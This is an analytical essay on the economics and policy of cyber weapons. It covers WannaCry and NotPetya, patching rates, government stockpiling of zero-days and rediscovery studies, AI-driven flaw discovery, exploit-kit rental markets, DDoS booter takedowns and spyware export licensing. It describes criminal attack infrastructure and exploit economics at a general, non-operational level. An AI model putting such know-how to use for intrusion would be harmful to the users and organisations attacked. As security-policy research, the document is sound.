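NotPetya looked like ransomware, but victims who paid had no way to get their files back. The attackers got in through an update to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for taxes. Microsoft initially counted about 12,500 affected machines in Ukraine and found infections in 64 other countries. Most of the damage must have been outside that count, because the Danish shipping company Maersk alone had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers.

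Maersk put its losses at up to $300 million, and FedEx lost about $400 million through its European subsidiary TNT. The American drug company Merck claimed $1.4 billion from its insurers. The White House estimated the worldwide total at $10 billion. The estimates for both attacks are rough, and nobody has published the calculations behind the White House figure.

Only part of that $10 billion can count as damage from the leak. NotPetya used EternalBlue and another of the leaked exploits, but it also stole passwords, which let it spread from one unpatched computer to patched ones on the same network. A company that had updated 99 of its 100 machines might still have lost most of them.

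### How much the patch could have protected

The NSA's warning gave Windows users 59 days to protect themselves before WannaCry and 105 before NotPetya. As an illustration, if the share of machines without the patch halved every 30 days, the share left after *d* days would be 0.5^(*d*/30), or about 26 per cent at the start of WannaCry and 9 per cent at the start of NotPetya.

Measured patching rates vary a good deal around that assumption. *SoK* (Lbath, Suri and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on software flaws and AI, cites measurements of 8.4 million vulnerable machines. Half had the patch within 27 days where updates installed silently, and within 41 days where people had to act. In companies, a patch for ordinary desktop software can take more than six months to reach 90 per cent of machines. The table applies each rate to the dates of 2017, although none was measured for the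 EternalBlue patch itself.

| Speed of patching | Unpatched at WannaCry (59 days) | Unpatched at NotPetya (105 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Half every 27 days, silent updates | 22% | 7% |
| Half every 30 days, illustration | 26% | 9% |
| Half every 41 days, manual updates | 37% | 17% |
| 90% in six months, company desktops | 48% | 27% |

So the warning helped even at the slowest of these rates. If the Shadow Brokers had published the tools in January instead of only advertising them, every Windows computer would have been vulnerable, and no patched machines would have slowed a worm's spread.

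A steady rate of halving fits the number of unpatched computers much better in the first months than in later years, because some owners never update. At 30 days per halving, a billion unpatched computers would have shrunk to fewer than fifty after two years. But in May 2019 Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet, still listed up to 1.7 million vulnerable machines, not counting those inside private networks. In August 2018, a variant of WannaCry had stopped production at the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC by infecting machines that lacked the March 2017 patch.

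The security company Kaspersky found that nearly all the WannaCry-infected computers it could see ran Windows 7, for which a patch had been available since March. People often blamed the attack on Windows XP, an old system that Microsoft no longer supported and patched for free only after the attack began. The health service's computer staff had sent hospitals warnings about the Windows 7 patch in March and April, but hospitals still needed time and people to install it.

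### Keeping a flaw or reporting it

A government that finds a zero-day can keep it for spying or report it to the software's maker. The government's own citizens often use the same software as its targets, so keeping the flaw secret leaves both exposed, while reporting it protects everyone who installs the patch, including the targets.

In the United States, several agencies debate whether to disclose a security flaw through a procedure called the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published its rules in November 2017, six months after WannaCry. Officials are supposed to consider how widely people use the product, how likely others are to find the flaw, how much harm it could do and how much intelligence it yields. Departments such as Commerce and Treasury take part, and the NSA does the administrative work. Agreements with foreign governments or private sellers can keep a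 flaw out of the process.

The government disclosed 39 flaws in the 2023 fiscal year, according to the first annual figures to become public, and it had considered ten of them in an earlier year. The figures do not include the number it kept secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether the process favours disclosure, as officials say it does.

The risk side of the decision is roughly this:

*expected harm of keeping a flaw = (chance that someone else finds it + chance that the exploit escapes) × damage before enough people install a patch*

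EternalBlue did its damage after it was stolen, but most of the public debate has been about the chance that someone else will find the same flaw independently. Theft is also worse in one respect, because it can expose an agency's whole collection at once, while independent researchers usually find one flaw at a time.

Exploits can also spread without being stolen. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a Chinese espionage group had used versions of Equation Group tools since March 2016, a year before the Windows leak. Symantec thought the group had most likely reconstructed the tools after seeing them in an attack. The former NSA official had described this danger, since using an exploit gives the target a chance to copy it. Insiders have also sold exploits, and AI companies have to guard model weights against the same kinds of loss.

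### How often others find the same flaw

Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, studied 207 exploits from 2002 to 2016 for *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017). A private group of exploit developers gave them access to the data, which outsiders almost never see. The average exploit lasted 6.9 years before someone else publicly revealed the flaw behind it. In a typical year, others discovered and disclosed about 5.7 per cent of the flaws in the collection.

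A 5.7 per cent annual chance compounds to about one in three over 6.9 years (1 − 0.943^6.9). The rest of the RAND data suggests that a stockpile is less safe than this. A quarter of the exploits in the survival analysis had lost their secrecy within about eighteen months and half within about five years, so others had revealed more than half by 6.9 years.

The two results differ because Ablon and Bogart calculated them from different sets of exploits. The 5.7 per cent is the median of the yearly shares, so a few bad years hardly affect it. Its data also include flaws that programmers removed by accident when rewriting code and flaws whose status the developers could not determine. The survival analysis excludes both groups. The survival figures are more useful to an official deciding whether to keep a flaw for several years.

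*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) looked at a different population, more than 2,600 serious flaws reported to the makers of widely used open-source software. A second person reported the same flaw in 12.7 per cent of cases overall, ranging from 10.8 per cent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 per cent for the Android phone system. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in Chrome and Android came within a month of the first report.

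It would be wrong to compound those rates over 6.9 years, which would give a chance of between 55 and 82 per cent. Rediscoveries came mostly in the first weeks, and people have little reason to report a flaw again once the maker issues a patch. The second reason also means the counts probably miss some rediscoveries.

Herr and colleagues went further in their first version, in July 2017, suggesting that flaws the American government was keeping secret might account for up to a third of all zero-days detected in use each year. They removed this claim in October, after discovering that many of the duplicates in Chrome's records came from Google's own automatic testing or from one person reporting twice. The revised paper makes no estimate for the NSA's collection, because nobody outside government knows what is in it.

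Much of the gap between the two studies probably arises because different kinds of people found the flaws. People who report flaws for a reward tend to search the same popular products with similar tools, so they often find the same flaws. Professional exploit developers may look in less obvious places, and their customers want flaws that last. The RAND collection is therefore a better guide to what an intelligence agency holds, though it is small and comes from a single group.

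But both studies count only discoveries that somebody reported. If a Russian or Chinese agency finds a flaw that the NSA is keeping and says nothing, that discovery appears in neither study. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* makes a similar point: the RAND study measures how often flaws become public, which is not quite what critics of stockpiling worry about. The true chance that a rival knows about the same flaw must be at least as high as the published figure, but nobody can say how much higher.

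Ablon and Bogart saw that a low rediscovery rate could support keeping flaws secret whether flaws are common or rare. If they are common, reporting one protects people only a little, since attackers will find another. If they are rare and hard to find, rivals are unlikely to come across the same one. But a 5 per cent chance of another WannaCry carries a large expected loss, which may outweigh the value of even a useful exploit.

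### What AI bug-finding has changed

The spread of AI systems that find software flaws should make those flaws harder to keep secret. Nobody has repeated the RAND study with 2026 data. The best substitute is Lbath and colleagues' analysis of public records, in which newly published flaws rose from 39,638 in the first ten months of 2025 to 89,749 in the same months of 2026.

Old flaws are the most informative here, because a long-lived exploit depends on a flaw that others have overlooked for years. Counting only flaws of known age, people reported serious flaws at least ten years old 6 to 11 times as often from July to October 2026 as in 2025. The number of decade-old flaws changes slowly, so the chance of someone reporting any particular one has probably risen a great deal.

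By a crude calculation, if the same increase applied to the RAND collection, the average life of an exploit would fall from 6.9 years to between 8 and 14 months, and the yearly chance of disclosure would rise from 5.7 per cent to between 30 and 48 per cent. The real change for an intelligence agency is probably smaller. The age of the flaw is known for most records about Linux, the open-source operating system, but for only 2 to 3 per cent of the others. Fewer than 3 per cent of the 2026 records credit AI systems, but most records name no tool at all, so AI's share of the increase is unknown.

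The increase is also likely to be uneven. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) explains that AI developers have concentrated on errors in how programs handle memory, because a test can quickly confirm them. Ablon and Bogart found no characteristic that predicted whether an exploit would last, but the type of error may now do so, with memory errors found sooner than mistakes in a program's logic. An agency that wants lasting exploits could then choose ones that rely on logic mistakes.

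There is less evidence on whether AI makes two people more likely to find the same flaw. *Agentic Fuzzing* (2026) describes one case, in which an AI system found a flaw in Chrome's code a day after Google's own testing tools had. Such collisions would probably become common as thousands of people run similar models on the same programs. Lbath and colleagues counted 10,326 people and organisations credited with finding a flaw in the first ten months of 2026, up from 3,987 a year earlier, so at least more of them are searching.

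AI can also help a company find a flaw when all it knows is that the flaw exists. Schneier (2026), in *Entries Tagged "vulnerabilities"*, makes this point about a tool that extracts data from locked iPhones. Apple's engineers had learned that there must be a flaw, and he presumed that they could now find it. If he is right, an agency risks losing an exploit as soon as a target realises that someone got in, even if the exploit leaves no copy behind.

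Fixing flaws has not sped up in the same way. In the disclosure programme that Lbath and colleagues examined, makers took a median of 96 to 119 days to release a fix in every year from 2016 to 2026. This leaves a period when several groups know about a flaw and nobody has patched it. A government with a secret exploit has more reason to disclose the flaw, because the exploit will not last as long and AI makes a replacement easier to find. But its report would join a long queue. Microsoft fixed about 972 flaws in September 2026 alone, which was a record.

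Owners may also have less time to install a patch. Mandiant, a security company that Lbath and colleagues cite, found that the average time from a patch to the first attack fell from 63 days in 2018 and 2019 to 5 days in 2023. The earlier figure is close to the 59 days between the patch and WannaCry. If the number of unpatched machines halved every 30 days, as in the illustration, 89 per cent would still be unpatched on the fifth day.

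That fall came before AI systems were finding flaws in real software. Figures for the years since then conflict, partly because analysts count different things:

- For flaws that the American government listed as exploited within 90 days of publication, Lbath and colleagues found a median delay of 2 to 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026, with no trend.
- The security company VulnCheck, which includes flaws that attackers took longer to use, saw the median fall from 120 days to 80 in the first half of 2026, as Joos (2026) reports.
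- In the data behind *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the share of exploited flaws that attackers used on or before the day of disclosure has roughly tripled since 2018.

### Punishing the states behind the attacks

The United States and its allies also tried to discourage North Korea and Russia from using such tools again.

| Response | WannaCry (North Korea) | NotPetya (Russia) |
|---|---|---|
| Public blame | December 2017 | February 2018 |
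| American criminal charges | One programmer in 2018, two more men in 2021 | Six military intelligence officers in 2020 |
| American sanctions | The programmer and his employer in 2018, the Lazarus hacking group in 2019 | Russia's military intelligence service in 2018 |
| European Union sanctions | The programmer's employer in 2020 | A military intelligence unit in 2020 |

Officials had several aims. Charges set out detailed evidence, which helps other governments join in assigning blame and shows hackers that they are less anonymous than they thought. The people named can no longer safely travel to countries that might extradite them. Sanctions freeze any property they have within reach and forbid companies to deal with them. Above all, officials hoped that the governments ordering such attacks would decide they were not worth the consequences.

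There is no public record that any of the nine men has been arrested. They worked for governments that had no intention of surrendering them, and the risk of arrest abroad probably made little difference to a North Korean programmer, who would rarely have travelled overseas anyway.

North Korean hackers have since stolen far more than WannaCry earned. The FBI blamed them for taking about $620 million from the online game Axie Infinity in 2022 and about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in 2025. The theft from Binance, another exchange, on or about 29 October 2026 was larger. *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) puts the amount at more than $6.3 billion.

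The FBI attributes the Binance theft to TraderTraitor, its name for a North Korean hacking campaign. In 2022 American agencies identified TraderTraitor as the Lazarus Group, which they also blame for WannaCry. Lazarus is a loose label for several teams, so different people may have carried out the theft and WannaCry. But deterrence was supposed to influence the North Korean government, which employs all of them.

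Sanctions may even give North Korea more reason to steal. Radcliffe's *FBI Says North Korea Behind $6 Billion Binance Crypto Theft* reports warnings from American officials that the country uses stolen cryptocurrency to get round sanctions and pay for its weapons programmes. A government already cut off from most of the world's banks has little to fear from further financial penalties.

The Russian unit behind NotPetya, which researchers call Sandworm, also continued its attacks. Ukrainian officials said they stopped it from cutting off electricity in April 2022, and they blamed it for a December 2023 attack that disabled the country's largest mobile phone network. Russia was by then fighting a full-scale war in Ukraine, and an indictment in Pennsylvania seems unlikely to have changed its plans there.

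Supporters of these measures can reply that outsiders can't see successful deterrence, because they don't know which attacks the two governments considered and rejected. Neither government has released another worm that did as much indiscriminate damage around the world as NotPetya, and Russia's later attacks in Ukraine mostly did not spread to other countries. Perhaps the blame and sanctions persuaded Russian commanders to control their tools more carefully, or at least to avoid hitting companies in countries that might retaliate.

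That is a fair reply, but other explanations fit the same facts. NotPetya also damaged Russian companies, including the oil producer Rosneft, which gave Russia a reason to avoid another worm. Exploits as good as EternalBlue are rare, and more computers now update themselves. North Korea had a simpler reason to change its methods, since WannaCry brought in about $140,000 and a single theft from a cryptocurrency exchange can bring in billions. The record supports only the conclusion that punishment did not stop either government from attacking, though it may have affected whom they attacked and how.

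After the Binance theft, American agencies also tried to make the money harder to use. The FBI published the cryptocurrency addresses holding it and asked exchanges to block transactions with them. Blocking can work even if nobody in North Korea fears prosecution, but the exchanges have to act quickly. Greig reported that by 2 November the hackers had already spent days moving the funds through thousands of transactions that appeared to be automated.

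## Exploit kits: hacking tools rented to criminals

The governments of North Korea and Russia protected the hackers behind WannaCry and NotPetya. People who hack for money usually have less protection, and few of them could write an exploit as good as EternalBlue. From about 2006 they could buy or rent an *exploit kit*, a packaged set of exploits, from someone more skilled. Russian police arrested the developer of the leading kit in 2013, and in 2016 its successor vanished within about a week of another round of Russian arrests. These cases give some idea of whether police can take a hacking tool away from people who already use it.

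### How the rental business worked

An exploit kit ran on a web server. Criminals tampered with ordinary websites so that a visitor's browser contacted the kit without the visitor noticing. The kit identified the visitor's software, tried an exploit for a flaw in it and, if that worked, installed whatever program the customer had chosen, such as ransomware or a password stealer.

In *Manufacturing Compromise* (2012), Grier, Ballard and colleagues examined 77,000 malicious web addresses and found kits installing at least 32 families of malicious software. A kit called Blackhole accounted for 29 per cent of the addresses. Other criminals made a living by supplying victims. One service paid website owners between 80 cents and $3 per thousand visitors and sent those visitors to Blackhole. Screenshots of Blackhole's control panel showed that the kit infected 9 to 14 per cent of visitors. At those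 rates, the traffic needed to infect one computer cost between half a cent and about three cents.

Early kits sold for a one-time fee. A licence to use one called Phoenix on a single web domain cost $400 in 2009 and at least $2,200 by 2012. Blackhole's author, a Russian named Dmitry Fedotov who called himself Paunch, also rented out ready-made servers and handled the hosting and updates. The rent was $500 to $700 a month, plus $50 for a service that disguised the customer's program from antivirus software (KrebsOnSecurity, 2016). The Russian security company Group-IB estimated that Fedotov had more than 1,000 customers and earned $50,000 a month. That income equals only about 100 full-month rentals, so most customers must have rented occasionally or stopped renting.

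Renting removed most of the need for skill. Customers logged in to a simple web page that listed their victims, and many kits came with technical support, as Malwarebytes' *Tools of the Trade* describes. Customers still needed web traffic and malware to install, but they could buy both.

The same arrangement made customers dependent on the supplier. A kit's exploits lost value as people installed patches, so the supplier had to keep finding or buying new ones. Fedotov worked with a broker who advertised a $100,000 budget for zero-days and later doubled it. The web domains that hosted kits lasted a median of 2.5 hours, according to Grier and colleagues, so customers also needed a constant supply of new domains. Customers who rented a server never held the code, like users of a closed AI model, so they would be left with very little if Fedotov stopped work.

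### Blackhole after its author's arrest

Russian police arrested Fedotov in October 2013. As the news spread, a website that customers used to disguise Blackhole went offline, and Malwarebytes' *Blackhole exploit kit author reportedly arrested, changes already noticeable* (2013) reported the outage within hours. A Moscow court later sentenced him to seven years in a penal colony. Brian Krebs of KrebsOnSecurity thought the Russian authorities had acted because some of Fedotov's customers were robbing Russian banks.

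Blackhole nearly disappeared. Cisco (2014), a maker of network equipment, published counts of exploit kit attacks since January 2014 that total 593, only 14 of them from Blackhole. Oddly, Cool had the most, with 160, although Fedotov had also financed that $10,000-a-month kit. Either someone kept Cool running without him or Cisco's labels were unreliable.

Cisco also reported that the number of exploit kits had dropped by 87 per cent since the arrest. This figure has several problems as evidence that the arrest worked. Cisco's chart of the decline covers only January to April 2014, so it begins about three months after the arrest and shows no earlier level for comparison. CIO (2014) took the 87 per cent to mean web requests to exploit kits, not the number of kits. Oracle also began blocking a common way of attacking its Java software in January 2014, which may have caused some of the fall.

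Fedotov's arrest left Blackhole's customers without a supplier. Rivals became more active, but half a year later Cisco could see no clear leader. The arrest had made the top position more attractive, and Fedotov's former broker raised his budget for building a new kit to $450,000. Sophos' *A closer look at the Angler exploit kit* shows that one rival, Angler, had begun to dominate the market by May 2015. Within about eighteen months of the arrest, criminals could rent a better kit than Blackhole.

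### Angler's disappearance

A gang called Lurk, which allegedly stole more than $45 million from Russian banks and companies, built Angler to install its own software. In 2013 the gang began renting it to others. Kaspersky's *Angler by Lurk* (2016) suggests that the gang needed the money because better security at the banks had cut its earnings and it still had staff to pay.

Angler cost a few thousand dollars a month, several times as much as Blackhole, but customers evidently thought it was worth the price. The Register (2016) reported that Angler's share of exploit kit infections rose from 17 to 40 per cent in two years, and SecurityWeek reported that it accounted for about two-thirds of exploit kit traffic in early 2016. Cisco's researchers found that a single customer was responsible for up to half of Angler's activity, targeting as many as 90,000 people a day and making more than $30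 million a year.

In June 2016 Russian authorities announced about 50 arrests connected with Lurk. Angler disappeared within a week, according to Nick Biasini, a researcher at Cisco. He had traced about 85 per cent of Lurk's known control domains to one registration account, which also held domains that Angler used. Angler had also stopped for several weeks at the start of the year, but most customers had waited for it to return. This time they moved to two rivals, Rig and Neutrino.

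Neutrino doubled its price from $3,500 to $7,000 and stopped offering weekly rentals, as sellers do when a competitor has left the market and its customers still want to buy.

Yet the rivals replaced only a small part of the lost activity. Proofpoint's *Is Angler EK Sleeping with the Fishes?* reports that exploit kit traffic had fallen by 96 per cent since the beginning of April, two months before the announcement. Proofpoint's researchers, quoted by Security Affairs, saw Angler's traffic dropping sharply by mid-May. Another large kit, Nuclear, had also shut down, shortly after two security companies published research about it. The arrests therefore can't explain the whole fall, unless the police had begun detaining people well before they said so.

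Some of the damage also continued by other routes. Necurs, a network of infected computers that emailed ransomware and software that steals from bank accounts, went quiet at about the same time as Angler but returned after three weeks.

### Arrests or disappearing targets

Exploit kits never regained the prominence they had when Angler was active. The arrests may be one reason, but browsers were also becoming much harder to attack. Kits relied on flaws in browsers and in add-ons such as Java and Adobe's Flash player, which many people seldom updated. Browser makers increasingly installed patches automatically, and software companies restricted or dropped the add-ons.

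Sophos's data show the effect of removing a target. None of the Angler infections that the company collected over four weeks in April 2015 came through Java. Internet Explorer accounted for 59 per cent and Flash for 41 per cent. Sophos credited Oracle's change with starting the move away from Java, but the change took time to work. Cisco still found Java involved in 93 per cent of the compromises it detected in May 2014. Trend Micro's *Exploits as a Service* (2016) names Flash as the software that kits attacked most, and Flash was then on more than a billion connected systems. Adobe stopped supporting it at the end of 2020, and Microsoft retired Internet Explorer for most users in 2022.

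To separate the two causes, researchers would need to measure more than the total number of infections:

*infections = visits that reach a kit × share of those visits in which an exploit works*

An arrest should suddenly reduce the number of visits but leave the success rate of the surviving kits mostly unchanged. Automatic updates should gradually lower the success rate of every kit. Blackhole's recorded success rate was 9 to 14 per cent, and rates of this kind for each year from 2012 to 2020 would do much to settle the question.

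Prices would also help show whether arrests or software updates were the main cause of the decline. Losing a supplier makes the remaining kits more expensive, as happened with Neutrino, while losing targets makes every kit worth less. Researchers could also compare countries. If updates were the main cause, infections should have stayed high where people kept old versions of Internet Explorer and Flash for longer. If arrests were, infections should have fallen everywhere at once.

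A more capable kit replaced Blackhole after its author was arrested, but no kit of similar reach lasted after Angler vanished. The police had done much the same thing both times. By 2016, however, the next author had fewer flaws to exploit, since Java was largely useless to attackers and Flash was being phased out. Two cases can't prove much, but they fit the view that arrests caused the sudden drops and the loss of targets made the second drop last.

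### When the source code is public

Arrests could hurt Blackhole and Angler because their customers depended on a supplier. Criminals who wanted Zeus, a toolkit for stealing bank passwords, no longer had that dependence after its source code leaked in 2011, because any programmer could then adapt it and sell the result. Most of Blackhole's customers used the kit to install either Zeus or Citadel, a program that other criminals had built from the leaked code.

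Researchers have traced at least six named programs to the Zeus leak: Ice IX, Citadel, KINS, Panda Banker, Floki Bot and Terdot. That list excludes Gameover Zeus, which American prosecutors attribute to Evgeniy Bogachev, the man they say wrote the original Zeus. They charged him in 2014 but could not arrest him because he was in Russia. His arrest would not have affected the other programs.

Mirai is a better test because its creators did end up in court. It took over badly protected devices such as cameras and home routers and used them to launch *distributed denial-of-service* (DDoS) attacks, which flood a website or connection with so much traffic that it stops working. On 30 September 2016, one of the creators published the source code on HackForums, a large hacking forum, apparently because he feared arrest and wanted an excuse for having a copy. Three weeks later, a Mirai network attacked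 Dyn, a company that helps browsers find websites, and made Twitter, Netflix and PayPal unreachable for many people.

In September 2018 an American court sentenced three men for writing and using Mirai. They received probation and community service because they had helped the investigators. By then other people had built Satori, Masuta, OMG and Wicked from the published code. Echobot, Mukashi, Moobot and Aisuru appeared after the sentencing, and Aisuru carried out some of the largest DDoS attacks on record in 2025. These eight are a minimum, since many people run slightly altered copies that nobody names. An exact count is difficult because security companies sometimes give one program several names.

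Police can still target the servers that control each network of infected machines, but anyone with the source code can set up another network without updates from the original author. Mirai mostly guessed factory-set passwords, which stay the same until the owner changes them or replaces the device. A leaked set of browser exploits would have stopped working much sooner.

### Deterring the buyers and sellers of DDoS attacks

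The Cambridge Cybercrime Centre and its collaborators have made the most careful measurements of what deters online criminals by studying *booters*. A booter is a website that carries out DDoS attacks for customers, typically for $10 to $20 a month. Many customers are young and use booters to disconnect opponents from online games.

*Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) used five years of data from decoy computers around the world. The decoys resemble the misconfigured machines that booters bounce traffic off, so they record many attacks as they happen. The researchers also collected the running totals of attacks that booters display to attract customers. Operators could fake these totals, but statistical tests found little sign of it, and the totals grew more slowly at the same times as the decoys recorded fewer attacks.

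The researchers then built a statistical model of weekly attacks, based on the long-term trend and the season, and checked whether attacks fell below the expected number after police acted. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to a larger campaign that began in December 2022.

| Measure | Date | Effect on attacks | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|
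| Arrests | 2015 to 2018 | A short dip | About two weeks |
| Prison and other sentences | 2015 to 2018 | No consistent effect | None |
| HackForums closes its booter market | October 2016 | A fall worldwide | 13 weeks |
| Warning adverts on Google in Britain | December 2017 to June 2018 | British attacks stopped growing while others rose | About as long as the adverts ran |
| FBI seizes 15 domains, three arrests | December 2018 | Down by a third | At least 10 weeks |
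| Police seize 49 domains, seven arrests | December 2022 | Down 20 to 40 per cent | About six weeks |
| Police seize 13 domains | May 2023 | No clear effect | None |

The two-week figure for arrests comes from Glasgow City of Science and Innovation's summary of the 2019 study. Accounts of 2018 differ somewhat, since Vu and colleagues estimate that recovery after the FBI's operation took about six weeks. In *DDoS Hide & Seek*, Kopp, Santanna and colleagues (2019) examined five months of traffic at an internet exchange and two internet providers and also found only a temporary reduction.

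Britain's National Crime Agency spent a few thousand pounds on adverts telling people who searched for booters (DDoS-for-hire services) that DDoS attacks are illegal. Ben Collier told Professional Security that the adverts might not influence people already involved, but appeared to cut the number of newcomers dramatically. Similar adverts in other European countries had mixed results.

Court sentences made much less difference than the adverts, which reached people just as they were about to buy. A sentence comes years after the crime, and a teenager in another country may never hear of it.

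The December 2022 operation removed about half of all working booters at once. Of the 48 that lost their domains, 25 reopened, half of those within 19 hours, usually under a nearly identical address. But traffic to the new addresses stayed 80 to 90 per cent below that of the old ones. Attacks recovered anyway, because new booters appeared and the two largest survived. Those two carried out more than half of all self-reported attacks.

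Attack counts fell in all four of the sources Vu and colleagues used. Their model uses a logarithmic scale, so a coefficient *b* means that attacks changed by a factor of *e^b*. For one set of decoys, *b* was −0.4991, so attacks fell by about 39 per cent (*e*^−0.4991 ≈ 0.61). The same conversion gives the other figures.

| Source of the counts | Fall after December 2022 | 95 per cent confidence interval |
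|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | 39% | 3% to 62% |
| AmpPot decoys | 43% | 13% to 63% |
| Netscout, a network security company (the attack type booters most use) | 16% | 4% to 26% |
| Booters' own totals | 13% | 5% to 20% |

The intervals are wide, and the figures may overstate the effect of the police operation. DDoS attacks often decline around Christmas, and two of the four sources recorded a significant fall in December 2021, when there was no such operation. Vu and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper limit.

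The following May, police seized 11 booters, nine of them for a second time, and all 11 came back. The operators who were easily discouraged had probably left already. Vu and colleagues did find that HackForums users no longer assumed that booters were legal or that police would ignore them. Fake booters set up by the National Crime Agency may have contributed to this change, because customers could no longer be sure who ran a site.

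### What carries over to exploit kits

Booters are an unusually easy target for police. Collier and colleagues call it "unusual" that police interventions work at all, and point out that running a booter is tedious, low-status work that takes only moderate technical skill. Few customers take precautions; only about 2 per cent of visits to the seized sites came through public proxies or similar services that hide the visitor's address.

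Warnings would probably have achieved much less with exploit kit customers, because someone who paid several thousand dollars a month to infect strangers with ransomware already knew it was a crime. Seizing domains would not have done much either, since kits already changed domains several times a day.

Arresting the supplier may do more damage to an exploit kit than to a booter. An operator who loses a booter can copy the site to a new address, and many did overnight. A kit needs people who can find or buy good exploits month after month, who are harder to replace than a website. This may be why neither Blackhole nor Angler recovered.

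But Western police could not have relied on such arrests. Russian police made both arrests, and both groups had links to thefts from Russian banks, so other criminals in Russia may have learned to rob only foreigners.

Payments are another chokepoint. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, their revenue fell sharply, and many switched to cryptocurrency, which their customers found less convenient. Exploit kit sellers had more determined customers, who would probably have put up with the inconvenience.

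### The criminal market in 2026

Criminals no longer depend on browser exploit kits, but they still rent tools from one another. Ransomware gangs lend their software to partners in return for a share of the ransoms. One such gang, LockBit, reappeared a week after an international police operation against it in 2024. Other sellers offer stolen passwords or access to company networks that someone else has already broken into. Their buyers do not need a browser exploit, and automatic updates do not stop an intruder who logs in with a real password.

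Exploits are still important for attacking equipment that companies are slow to patch, and criminals have more than one source for them. Some exploit collections have reached criminals from spyware vendors. Some gangs also use unlicensed copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial tool for testing defences, and police and companies have tried to take down the servers running those copies. Booters are also still in business, and police seized 27 more in December 2024, two years after the operation that removed half the market.

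The wider criminal market in 2026 has no equivalent of the Cambridge data, so nobody can say with confidence how much of that market depends on a few suppliers. AI systems that find flaws could make those suppliers less important. Fedotov's broker thought he needed $450,000 to stock a new kit with browser exploits, and that expense helped limit the number of serious competitors. If criminals can find usable flaws with a model they run themselves, arresting the person who used to sell them exploits will achieve less.

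## Commercial spyware: licensing and sanctioning the companies that sell intrusion tools

*Commercial spyware* secretly takes control of a phone or computer so that a police force or intelligence service can read the owner's messages, follow their movements and listen through the microphone. The best-known product, Pegasus from the Israeli company NSO Group, has infected phones without their owners tapping on anything. The people behind the exploit kits Blackhole and Angler also made tools for breaking into other people's devices, but they had to hide from the police, whereas companies that sell spyware to governments have offices, shareholders and often an export licence.

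A government can pressure a company in more ways than it can a gang. It can refuse a licence, stop buying its products, freeze its bank accounts or deny visas to its staff, and the company's victims can sue. But many governments that regulate spyware also use it, so they have tried to restrain the trade without ending it.

### A definition that caught security researchers

The Wassenaar Arrangement, the group of states that had agreed to limit exports of mass-market encryption in 1998, added spyware to its lists in December 2013. Its members, then 41, decide by consensus which weapons and dual-use goods should need an export licence, so Russia, as a member, can block any change. Each member writes the list into its own law and chooses which licences to grant. The Arrangement has no inspectors and cannot punish a member that approves every application. Israel applies the lists although it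 is not a member.

The 2013 entries concerned *intrusion software*. To count, a program had to be designed or modified to avoid detection or defeat a device's protections. It also had to take or alter data, or make another program run instructions from outside. That definition covers spyware, but also most exploits, including those researchers write to prove that a flaw is real.

Members controlled the systems that create, deliver and operate intrusion software, such as the control panel a spyware company installs for a police force. They left the intrusion software itself uncontrolled; controlling it might have turned any traveller with an infected phone into an illegal exporter. They also controlled the technology for developing intrusion software, and this entry caused much of the trouble because "technology" in export law includes know-how. Published information was exempt, so a researcher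 could post an exploit online without permission but might need a licence to explain it privately to a software maker abroad.

The American Commerce Department proposed its version of the Wassenaar entries in May 2015. Exporters would have needed a licence for every country except Canada, and officials would normally have refused one for products containing zero-days. The department received more than 200 comments, most of them critical. Google warned that it might need thousands or even tens of thousands of licences, because its engineers in different countries discuss flaws by email, in bug trackers and in person. Japan had already adopted the entries, and that autumn the legal complications led Hewlett-Packard to pull out of a phone-hacking contest in Tokyo that was held to find flaws and report them to manufacturers.

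The department dropped its draft and persuaded the other members to renegotiate. In December 2017 the members exempted ordinary software updates, as well as technology exchanged for responding to a cyberattack or for *vulnerability disclosure*, which means reporting a flaw to someone who can fix it. They also narrowed the entries on equipment and software to tools for creating, delivering, or commanding and controlling intrusion software.

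The United States published its rule in October 2021, and it took effect in March 2022, more than eight years after the original agreement. Under the rule, most exports to most countries don't need a licence. Exporters do need one to sell to governments in a long list of countries, or to any buyer they have reason to know will break into systems without the owners' permission.

The exemptions met the researchers' main objection because they depend on why someone shares an exploit. But even a well-drafted rule does little to prevent abuse unless licensing officials look closely at the customers.

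### Hacking Team's licence

Hacking Team, a company in Milan, sold governments Remote Control System, a product that took over computers and phones. In autumn 2014, Italian officials halted the company's exports, then relented after it lobbied its contacts in government. The European Union adopted the Wassenaar entries at the end of that year. In 2015, Italy's economic development ministry gave the company a *global authorisation*, which let it sell to dozens of countries without asking for approval of each contract.

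In July 2015 an intruder published about 400 gigabytes of Hacking Team's emails, contracts and source code. The company's customers included security services in Ethiopia, Bahrain, Egypt, Kazakhstan, Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan, as well as the FBI. Hacking Team had told United Nations investigators that it had no current business with Sudan, which was under an arms embargo. The files contained a 2012 contract with Sudan's intelligence service worth €960,000, and an internal customer list that marked Sudan and Russia as "not officially supported".

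Hacking Team signed many of these contracts before Italy required a licence for spyware, so they don't show that licensing failed. The ministry's mistake was to give a company with such customers general permission to export, instead of requiring a separate licence for each sale outside the European Union. It made that change only in the spring of 2016, many months after the leak.

Licensing could not control the leaked code. Within two days of the leak, Angler and two rival exploit kits were using one of Hacking Team's Flash exploits, before Adobe had issued a patch. Researchers later found spies using the leaked spyware against targets in Europe, and in 2020 Kaspersky found an implant, built from Hacking Team's source code, that hid in a computer's firmware.

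The company also survived, under a new owner that took it over in 2019 and renamed it Memento Labs. In October 2025 Kaspersky linked Memento's new spyware to attacks on organisations in Russia and Belarus, and Memento's chief executive confirmed that the spyware was the company's.

### Blacklists, purchasing bans and visas

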